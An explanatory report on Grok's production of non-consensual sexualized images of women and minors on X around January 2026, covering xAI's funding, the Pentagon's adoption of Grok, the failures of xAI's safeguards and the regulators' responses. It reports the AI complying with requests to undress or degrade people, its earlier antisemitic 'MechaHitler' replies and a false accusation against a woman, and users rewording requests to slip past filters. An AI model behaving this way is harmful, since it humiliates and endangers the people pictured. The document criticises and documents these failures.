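# xAI's $20 billion funding round and the Pentagon's adoption of Grok during the January 2026 deepfake scandal

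## Background: the companies, the people and the order of events

xAI, which Elon Musk founded and runs, owns the social network X and makes Grok, the chatbot built into it. In the last days of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok publicly produced large numbers of these images, including some of minors. On January 6, 2026, as the outcry grew, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors. On January 12, the US Secretary of Defense announced that Grok would join the American military's own AI platform.

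### xAI, Grok and X

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released Grok that November. Grok is the name of both a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. On X, users can tag @Grok in a reply to someone else's post and get a public answer. xAI also offers the chatbot through a separate app and website, and it has a government version. This mattered a good deal in January 2026 because a restriction on one of these services doesn't apply to the others unless xAI restricts them too.

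Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for about $44 billion and soon renamed it X, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI acquires X at $33B valuation* (2025). On March 28, 2025, he announced that xAI had acquired X. Fortune (2025) reported that he valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, or $45 billion before subtracting $12 billion of debt. The deal was all stock, so X's owners received shares instead of cash. Musk controlled both companies. Both were also private, as Ortutay (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI*, so neither had to disclose its finances to the public. The $80 billion was therefore Musk's own figure and had not been tested on a stock market. It was well above the $50 billion at which xAI had reportedly been valued in its last funding round.

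The purchase put the image tool and the network that spread the images under one owner. Musk had given this as a reason for the deal, saying he wanted to combine "the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" of the two companies. Distribution made January different from earlier trouble with undressing software. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, reported that researchers considered the scale unprecedented because Grok, unlike other AI bots, in effect has a distribution system built in. In its funding announcement, xAI (2026) counted about 600 million people a month across X and the Grok apps.

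SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. The name changed again in October, to SpaceX Super Intelligence, after President Donald Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" when they mean AI. This report calls the company xAI throughout.

### Elon Musk, Pete Hegseth and the Pentagon

Besides xAI, Musk runs SpaceX, which hosted the Secretary's speech, and the carmaker Tesla, which invested in the funding round. The news agency AFP, in L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (2026), called him a close ally of Trump. Musk sat in on a cabinet meeting at the White House four days before he announced the purchase of X.

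Pete Hegseth heads the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). The Trump administration calls it the Department of War and him the Secretary of War, although Gizmodo noted that Congress has not enacted the change. Since late 2025, Hegseth has pushed the department's whole workforce to use commercial AI. On December 9, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a web platform for its roughly three million military and civilian staff, with Google's Gemini as the only available model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT*, reported that a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and people in one senior Army official's office wondered whether somebody had hacked them. Hegseth cleared up the confusion with a memo saying he expected every member of the department to log in and work AI into their daily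 routine immediately.

Two weeks after the launch, the Pentagon signed an agreement to add xAI's Grok models to the platform, with a first deployment planned for early 2026. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, also promised staff "real‑time global insights from the X platform", so the Pentagon was buying access to the social network as well as the model. Chu (2025), in *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations*, gives the date as Monday, December 22.

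### The failure of July 2025

The Pentagon's dealings with xAI began earlier, in the week after another public failure of Grok. On Friday, July 4, 2025, Musk wrote that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. By the following Tuesday, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", a name from the videogame Wolfenstein, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without being prompted to. In one widely seen thread, it purported to identify a woman from a screenshot, tagged an X account and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

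Late on Friday, July 11, the company apologized. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that an update had brought in "deprecated code" that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. By that account, Grok took its cue from X users and answered them in public. Half a year later, the undressing requests also came from X users, and Grok again answered in public.

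On the next working day, Monday, July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which buys and fields AI for the department, announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies may end up receiving far less. The office praised frontier AI companies in general as pioneers in addressing the benefits and risks of the technology (CDAO, 2025). The awards were probably already in progress when Grok failed the previous week, and nobody stopped them. All four have the same maximum and were announced together, and the office can hardly have negotiated them in six days. By January 2026, the Pentagon had therefore already gone ahead with xAI once in the immediate aftermath of a scandal.

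### Two legal terms

Much of the coverage uses "deepfakes" to mean AI-made or AI-altered pictures of real people, but the legal categories are narrower. A non-consensual intimate image is a picture of a real person that is sexual or shows them undressed, and that is produced or shared without their agreement. It may be a photograph or AI-made. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors. It is illegal in most countries, and many laws against it also cover AI-made images.

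Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, treats intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as "priority" illegal content, which platforms must take steps to keep from people in the UK. Ofcom (2026) wrote that the pictures in which Grok undressed people "may amount to" intimate image abuse or pornography, and that its sexualized images of children "may amount to" CSAM. This caution is warranted. A picture of a clothed woman whom Grok has put in a bikini is humiliating and sexualized, but whether it is legally an intimate image depends on the country and the picture. Researchers' counts of "sexualized" images are therefore not counts of crimes.

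### From late December to the end of January

- December 22, 2025: The Pentagon and xAI signed the agreement to put Grok on GenAI.mil.
- Late December: Requests to undress women became a trend on X. The research group AI Forensics drew its sample of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week of December 25 to January 1, as Computer Weekly reported.
- January 5, 2026: Ofcom contacted X and gave it until January 9 to explain what it was doing to protect users in the UK.
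- January 6: xAI announced its Series E, the company's fifth main round of selling new shares to investors, at $20 billion.
- January 8: The European Commission ordered X to preserve all internal documents and data about Grok.
- January 9: xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. The separate Grok app still made pictures for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).
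- January 10: Indonesia blocked Grok, the first country to do so.
- January 11: Malaysia followed.
- January 12: Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the UK's Online Safety Act.
- January 12: Hegseth announced at SpaceX's site in Texas that Grok would join GenAI.mil and "go live later this month".
- January 14: X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.
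- January 16: Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's Series E shares.
- January 28: Tesla disclosed the purchase in its quarterly update to shareholders.

Some accounts wrongly date the funding announcement to January 7, but xAI's own post is dated January 6. The difference affects how much anyone could have known at the time of the announcement. A 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, which found thousands of sexualized images an hour, ran from January 5 to 6, and the press did not report its results until January 7.

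Hegseth spoke at Starbase on Monday, January 12, but the speech is often misdated to January 13. SatNews' *Department of Defense Adopts SpaceX Iteration Model to Accelerate Defense Acquisition* (2026) dates the visit to "Tuesday, January 13", but the local television station KRGV had published *Hegseth calls for use of AI in defense department during Starbase visit* (2026) on its website the day before. Some of the confusion probably comes from a widely reprinted Associated Press story, Toropin and Klepper's *Pentagon embraces Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026), which appeared on the 13th but says in its first sentence that Hegseth spoke on Monday. The speech fell on the same day as Ofcom's decision to investigate, a coincidence that Toropin and Klepper noted.

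### What the dates leave open

The dates listed above don't show whether the images affected the decisions to fund xAI and adopt Grok. The investors and the Pentagon may have seen what Grok was doing and not minded. They may instead have committed themselves before the scandal and never reconsidered, or looked into it and concluded that xAI could fix the problem. These are different failings, if they are failings at all, and they call for different remedies.

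The list mostly records announcements, which come after decisions. xAI wrote on January 6 that it had "completed" a round that exceeded its $15 billion target. A $20 billion round takes time to arrange, so at least some investors must have decided before the first week of January. The Pentagon's case is clearer, since its agreement with xAI dates from December 22 and the first award from July. On January 12, Hegseth added only a promised month for the rollout and an appearance on stage with Musk.

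Even if the decision to adopt Grok came earlier, Hegseth could easily have left it out of his speech or waited a few weeks. He spoke three days after xAI had conceded that the tool needed limits, and after two governments had blocked it. Toropin and Klepper asked the Pentagon about the problems with Grok and got no immediate response. Investors and officials who settled on xAI in the autumn also had a record to examine, although the worst was still to come. Journalists had described Grok undressing women on X as early as May 2025, and the "MechaHitler" replies were half a year old when Hegseth spoke.

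Tesla's agreement is the only commitment on the list clearly signed after the scandal had peaked. However, Musk runs Tesla, and its shareholders were already suing him for founding xAI, as Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026) reported. Tesla also told them that it had bought on market terms consistent with those other investors had agreed to earlier. The price it paid is therefore weak evidence of how the images affected xAI's value to an independent investor.

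Timing can also mislead in the other direction. Grok went live on GenAI.mil at the end of August, not in January. A seven-month delay after a scandal looks like second thoughts, but it could equally be the ordinary pace of government security approval. Stronger evidence of the scandal's influence would be a dated risk review, a lower share price, a contract condition, or an official's written reply to an objector.

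### After January

- February 2, 2026: SpaceX acquired xAI in an all-stock deal that valued it at $250 billion.
- June 12: SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time, in the largest such offering in history.
- June 15: The US Justice Department disclosed in a court brief that Grok was in use within Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting program, which US forces had used in the war with Iran.
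- August 31: The Pentagon opened Grok to its staff on GenAI.mil, together with OpenAI's ChatGPT, as Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, reported the next day.

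## How Grok came to produce the images, and what xAI changed

### From a reply to a public picture

Grok could edit photographs on X for about eight months before using it to undress people in them became a trend. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law, dates each addition to the tool. In March 2025, xAI let users ask the @Grok account for new images, and about a month later for edits to existing ones. In July, it replaced the image model with Grok Imagine, which kept the face in an edited picture closer to the original. On December 23 and 24, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across X, including other people's.

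Of these routes, only @Grok's replies are public from the start. The chatbot inside X and the separate app and website show the edited picture only to the user, who can then share a link or post it. The new button led to the website, so people who used it had to post the result themselves. The @Grok account produced the pictures that researchers counted in January, using an editing function introduced in the spring.

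A request to @Grok passed through several stages, and xAI could have put a safeguard at each. The first stage was a reply to a photo, usually someone else's. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found that 95.3% of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. xAI could have let Grok edit a photo only for the person who posted it, or excluded the photos of anyone who opted out. Users could have got round either rule by saving the photo and posting it again, but that takes more effort than a one-line reply. xAI and X told the Privacy Commissioner that they had no process for getting consent from the people in the pictures. According to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), one performer told Bloomberg that she had posted a refusal and tried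 blocking Grok's account, but neither worked.

The second safeguard is a filter that checks the request's wording and any attached photo before the image model runs. xAI says it had safeguards, and Grok did leave some requests unanswered. But Bouchaud documented cases where Grok carried out openly sexual requests about a teenager's photo. Grok also carried out requests for extremist propaganda that were so explicit that Bouchaud judged the filtering of incoming text insufficient.

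A developer can make an image model bad at producing sexual material by keeping such material out of its training. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, reported that xAI once told staff on several teams to skip sexual content when they reviewed Grok's output, to avoid teaching the chatbot how to make it. By summer 2025 the rule had changed, and one person who worked on the image generator recalled hearing that it was fine to label AI-made nudes.

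Software can also examine the finished picture before anyone sees it, which helps when someone has described a sexual image in innocent words that a text filter will pass. X's system for finding child sexual abuse material mostly matched pictures against a database of known illegal ones, which would not include a picture Grok had just made. One of the people who spoke to Siddiqui and colleagues said that X's filters were ill-equipped for the new material.

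Finally, Grok posted the picture publicly, under the original photo. xAI could have sent it privately to the person who asked, which would have reduced the humiliation even if every other safeguard failed. Once a picture was up, the victim could only report it. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported edited pictures of her and heard nothing back. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X found no violation of its rules.

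### What the counts measured

Journalists and researchers measured Grok's output of sexualized images in five ways. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) counted requests. Bouchaud sampled images from the last week of December, and Bloomberg published Genevieve Oh's count from a 24-hour period in early January. Two larger estimates followed on January 22. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made one for The New York Times in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made the other, which The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

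| Who counted | Period | Material | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Ten minutes on January 2 | 102 public requests | Requests to put someone in a bikini | At least 21 fulfilled, 7 more in part |
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Images the @Grok account posted | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
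| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 images, from a total of 4.4 million | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 images, from a total of 4.6 million | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |

Only Reuters started from requests, so only its count measures how often Grok complied with them. Grok fully or partly complied with at least 28 of 102 requests, or 27%. The true share may have been higher, because most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes and the reporters could not always tell whether Grok had complied. They also could not immediately establish the identities or ages of most of the women. The sample covered only ten minutes around midday on one Friday, so it is a weak basis for any wider estimate.

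Bouchaud collected images without selecting for content and used Google's Gemini model to identify whether each showed a person and, if so, their apparent age, sex and clothing. A manual check of 100 images gave the same shares for clothing and sex. About 2% of the images, or roughly 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. This group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and people in any clothing. Bouchaud reviewed the group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the whole sample. Some of the children in the sample appeared to be under five. The collection ended on January 1, when the surge had just begun, and Bouchaud made no claims beyond the data collected.

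Oh counted 6,700 images an hour over one day, when the five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 new undressing images an hour. The comparison is a little uneven because Grok's figure includes merely suggestive pictures, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. The Bloomberg article doesn't describe how Oh sorted the images.

For the Times estimate, Conger and colleagues used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, for the total number of images Grok posted. They ran two AI models over the 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They then applied the share of sexualized images of women to the total for all nine days. CCDH drew its 20,000 images at random, sorted them with AI's help, and scaled up the result in the same way. It counted an image as sexualized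 if someone was in a sexual position, wore underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or was covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

The two totals differ by more than a million, although both teams started from nearly the same number of images. Almost the whole gap comes from what each team counted, since CCDH's total would have been about 1.9 million if it had found 41% of images sexualized, as the Times did. CCDH included men and children, but that explains only part of the gap. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, and the same share of CCDH's total would be about 2.4 million. The Times probably also applied a stricter test of what is sexual, and it called its estimate conservative.

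Oh's numbers are harder to reconcile with the others. Oh put the sexualized share of Grok's images at 85%, which would mean Grok posted roughly 7,900 images of all kinds an hour. The Times total works out to about 20,000 an hour. Either Grok posted fewer images than average on January 5 and 6, or Oh's collection missed a large part of them.

The estimate for children is the least certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000 over eleven days. With so few cases, chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add further error.

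None of the counts established whether the people pictured had consented. Some users surely asked Grok to edit their own photos, although Bouchaud's figures on replies suggest they were few. The counts also leave out what people made privately in the app and on the website, and what they made with the "Edit Image" button and posted from their own accounts. The companies have not supplied the missing information. X told the Privacy Commissioner that by March 6 it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it could not reliably produce such a breakdown for its app and website.

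### Why the rules were loose

Grok Imagine came with a "spicy mode" for adult content, and Musk pitched the chatbot as an edgier alternative to rivals with more safeguards (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX later warned investors about this mode. Adult content need not involve real people. OpenAI was planning an adult mode for ChatGPT at the time, and ChatGPT refused to put real people into sexualized clothing when Bloomberg tested it. But a model that draws nudity well can also add it to a photograph, so a company offering such a mode depends heavily on its filters to protect real people and children.

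Siddiqui and colleagues provide the best evidence of a commercial motive. In spring 2025, xAI asked employees who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and otherwise disturbing content. After Musk left his government role in May, he spent much of his time at the company and pushed a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to the chatbot. Weeks later, xAI released a flirtatious animated companion called Ani. The Post obtained Ani's instructions, which were to be jealous, possessive and sexually forward. Musk wanted Grok to catch up with ChatGPT, which had long ranked far above it in app stores.

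Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. From spring 2025 onward, the employee who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress people, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. The estimate is one person's impression and much higher than Reuters' 27%, but it suggests that the behavior was routine long before December.

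xAI did gain users in January. Worldwide daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December, according to data from the market research firm Sensor Tower cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. The app climbed into the top ten free iPhone apps. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. It is unclear from these figures how many people came to undress someone in a picture, since others may have read about Grok in the news or wanted to try its new model, which Musk was promoting in the same weeks. Nobody has shown how much money, if any, xAI made from the pictures.

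Virginia and Oregon go further in lawsuits they filed in November 2026, alleging that Musk's companies deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. Virginia claims that SpaceX saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in non-consensual images, according to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). The former employees' accounts are fairly strong evidence that xAI relaxed its rules on sexual content to win users, but weaker evidence that anyone there wanted pictures of people who had not consented. Ignoring repeated warnings looks more like indifference than a plan.

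### Who was responsible for safety inside xAI

xAI also had few people whose job was to prevent this. For most of 2025 its AI safety team consisted of two or three people, two sources told the Post, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. The team's task was to prevent major harms, such as people using Grok to build cyberweapons, so even those two or three weren't mainly working on images. Other responsibilities lay with a small group of senior leaders for product safety, AI safety and model behavior. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving, a few weeks before the new button appeared. X's own safety staff found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact.

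Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety (The Star, *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety*, 2026). His warnings concerned discrimination and information about weapons, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). If true, his claim is evidence of how xAI treated internal critics, but it doesn't show that he foresaw people using Grok to undress others in images.

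xAI did not complete a privacy impact assessment of Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after it released the tool. The assessment, which is meant to identify risks to people's personal information, still "did not accurately reflect" those risks, according to *What the OPC’s Grok decision means for your organization*, a summary of the Canadian findings by the law firm MLT Aikins.

After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one building models that detect abusive content. But Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who had led research and safety, announced his departure on February 10 (Nolan, 2026). The next day Musk reorganized the company into four areas: the chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine tool, and a project called Macrohard that aims to run a software company with AI agents. He told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's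 *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). An anonymous former employee quoted in *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* blamed Grok's turn to sexual content partly on the company letting its safety team go. The lack of a separate safety division proves little by itself, since safety staff can work inside product teams, but together with the earlier headcount it suggests that safety was a low priority at xAI.

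### How xAI and Musk explained it

The first apology was a post on Grok's account that a user had asked the chatbot to write, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). The post apologized for a sexualized image of two young girls that Grok had generated on December 28, and many people mistook it for a company statement. X gave the first official response on January 3, through its safety account. It blamed the users who made illegal content and threatened them with suspension and legal consequences, but did not apologize for what Grok could do or announce a fix, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

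Musk gave his fullest explanation on January 14, saying he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and follows the law of each country or state. He acknowledged that "adversarial hacking" of requests might sometimes lead to something unexpected, but said xAI fixes the bug immediately when that happens. He also said that in the United States, Grok's adult setting allows upper-body nudity of imaginary adults.

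Musk's denial that he knew of any images of naked minors is compatible with what CCDH and Bouchaud found, because they mostly counted people in revealing clothing, including swimwear. But a picture of a child can be sexual, and illegal, without nudity, so the denial doesn't address most of the complaint.

The claim about hacking is harder to accept. xAI and X also made a similar claim to the Privacy Commissioner, saying that "adversarial users" had got past the safeguards with innocent-sounding words. Some users did phrase requests that way, but AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that nobody needed to circumvent the safeguards, because plain, direct requests worked. Reuters' tally also consists of people simply asking for bikinis.

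The companies told the commissioner that they began investigating abuse of the function on December 28, but the first restriction came twelve days later. On December 31, while his staff were investigating, Musk advertised the function by sharing a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to that post. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before it and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, a fourteenfold rise. The trend was already growing and it was New Year's Eve, so the post may not account for the whole increase.

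In Canada, the companies also argued that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate, because they type the request. The commissioner rejected this because X and xAI built the tool, host it and offer it as a business. The companies are partly right, since a person who generates an undressed image of a stranger has done wrong even if the software allows it, but that doesn't explain why the software allowed it.

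### The paywall of January 9

xAI's first fix, the limit to paying subscribers, worked as a brake on volume, and Conger and colleagues found that the number of images fell significantly. It did not stop Grok from undressing people for those who paid, as Futurism noted in its running log of the affair.

AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. The group concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". X was asking abusive users to subscribe when it could have refused their requests. Requiring payment may still deter people who don't want to be traced, because it gives the company a name and a card number.

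### The block of January 14

Five days later, X announced that users of the @Grok account, including paying users, could no longer use it to put real people in revealing clothing. X and xAI also promised to block such pictures in their other services in places where the pictures are illegal.

AI Forensics found that the share of the public @Grok account's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to under 10% on January 13 and 14. Most of this sample predates the announcement, so xAI had probably begun tightening the filters before it said so, although the paywall may also have changed who was requesting images. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A filter that blocks particular garments, with no general rule against sexualizing strangers, would produce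 this result.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a test by nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain. They gave the chatbot fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, with invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the purpose was to degrade the person. When they tried again on January 27 and 28, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 requests.

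The success rate fell from 82% to 67%. With so few requests this could be chance, and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether it had changed anything. The test was also limited because the reporters had actually consented and never asked for nudity or explicit sex. The article doesn't separate the British results from the American ones, so it cannot show whether blocking by country worked. Still, the test was a very direct way to find out what Grok would do when told that someone objected. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests. Other companies already had filters that stopped these requests, so xAI could have built one too.

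The private services also produced more extreme material than the public account. AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of them containing nudity or sexual activity, and some containing deepfakes of politicians or people who may have been minors. The conversations show what Grok could still make, but they are weak evidence of how people normally use it, because the group does not explain how it chose them. On January 20, six days after the announcement, AI Forensics could still get Grok to produce sexualized images of people. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Grok still undressed men in images and that people could get round the new safeguards with creative wording.

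### The full paywall in March, and after

By March 19, xAI had restricted Grok Imagine to paying subscribers on its website and app as well, closing the free route that had stayed open since January. Like the first paywall, this reduced the number of users but did not restrict what subscribers could make.

In April, NBC News found dozens of AI-made sexual images and videos, according to a statement by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group (NCOSE, 2026). X replied that it prohibits users from making explicit deepfakes without consent and from using its tools to undress real people. In June, however, Wired found sexualized deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. The companies did not answer Wired's questions, but the material disappeared soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After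 xAI Pledge*. The presence of the images on the website doesn't show when they were made, but Social Media Today summarized Wired's findings as showing that Grok was still generating deepfake nudes on request.

The Privacy Commissioner was more cautious that same month. He acknowledged that X and xAI had by then added several layers of safeguards, but he left the complaint open because the companies had not demonstrated that the safeguards worked. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reported that he had also recommended suspending the tool until adequate protections were in place, and that the companies declined. xAI could have addressed the lack of evidence by publishing its refusal rates or letting outsiders test the filters.

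xAI has meanwhile acted on its view that the users are to blame. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to generate sexualized images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. The suit may deter others, but a lawsuit comes after the images exist.

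## What regulators, courts and app stores did

### Three countries block Grok

Governments in Southeast Asia were the first to go beyond questions and complaints. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, announced a temporary block on Grok on January 10, calling non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's communications regulator suspended access a day later. The Philippines blocked the chatbot on January 16 under its laws against child pornography and cybercrime. Governments can impose such blocks within days because they need cooperation from local internet providers but not from xAI.

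The blocks were short, and at least two were lifted on the basis of company assurances. The Philippines restored access on January 21, after xAI promised to remove tools that had raised child safety concerns. Malaysia followed on January 23, after X announced additional safety measures, and Indonesia let Grok resume on February 1.

It is hard to say how much the blocks achieved. X announced its own limit on editing pictures of real people on January 14, four days after Indonesia's block. But Ofcom had opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened another on January 14, so the limit can't be attributed to any single government. The promises were also weak. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain were still getting sexualized images from Grok in late January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access. Grok's safeguards may have been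 stronger in Malaysia, but safeguards that work only there don't stop someone abroad from editing a Malaysian woman's picture.

According to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), SpaceX told prospective investors in April that the inquiries could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast. Brazil had also banned X in 2024 after it refused to comply with a judge's order, and lifted the ban after X gave in.

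Japan had much weaker enforcement powers. On January 9, its Cabinet Office summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary, asked for improvements and handed over written questions. If nothing improved, the government could issue non-binding guidance under its AI Promotion Act, which carries no penalties. A week later, X had not replied. It had, however, met a January 9 deadline set by Ofcom, which can fine it.

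### Ofcom and the limits of the Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk that people in the UK will come across illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent them from seeing it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom judges whether a platform's systems are good enough. It gathers evidence, issues a provisional decision, hears the company's reply and makes a final decision. It can then order changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

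Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information in the week after it opened the case. On February 17 it announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok from Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such cases. The tests were to run through February and March.

By then Ofcom (2026) had explained that part of the problem lay outside its powers. The Act covers search results, pornography, and material that users share with each other. If a chatbot makes an image without searching the internet, the Act generally applies only if the image is pornographic or other users can see it. For pornography, the main duty is to check ages. Ofcom could therefore investigate X, where Grok posted its pictures in public, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app and website, where AI Forensics had found more extreme material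 than on the public account.

British criminal law also had a gap. Sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already an offence in January, even if the image was AI-made, but creating or requesting an AI-made one without consent became an offence only on February 6.

On January 9, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that all options were on the table, which the press took to include a ban on X. Ofcom would have had to persuade a court to order internet providers to block the site, or payment companies and advertisers to withdraw. Oliver Griffiths, who heads Ofcom's online safety work, told a House of Lords committee in October that Ofcom can begin the court process only while a site is in continuing breach of its duties, and that even a temporary order requires about as much evidence as a permanent one (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). He suggested that Parliament consider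 letting Ofcom order urgent temporary fixes itself. Under the existing rules, Ofcom probably could not have obtained a block after X announced new safeguards on January 14, because it would have had to show that those were failing as well.

On October 14, nine months into its investigation, Ofcom narrowed the scope. Investigators had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes see pornography on X that was supposed to be restricted to adults. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside its questions about children's safety duties without making a finding. The fix is the clearest change to come out of the investigation so far, but Ofcom noted that the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

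In its official case record, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom wrote that it was still gathering evidence and examining whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law. As of that update, it had issued no provisional decision, and it planned to report again before the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) was less cautious, describing the case as entering a phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties.

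Ofcom got quicker results by negotiating with X over illegal hate and terrorist content. In May it accepted commitments from X, and by October X had met its first targets for reviewing reports faster, although Ofcom was still worried about how well X removed such material.

### The European Commission

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, against the largest ones. On January 8, it ordered X to keep its records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026). On January 26, it opened a formal investigation, mainly into whether X had met its duties to assess and reduce the risks of building Grok into its platform, and to send the Commission a risk report before launching any Grok function with a critical impact on those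 risks, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system, PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* reported.

A breach of the duty to assess risks may be the easiest to prove, because the Commission doesn't have to decide whether each picture was illegal. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. X also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. X could reply that another company makes Grok, but that would be a weak defense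 of the @Grok account, which answers users on X.

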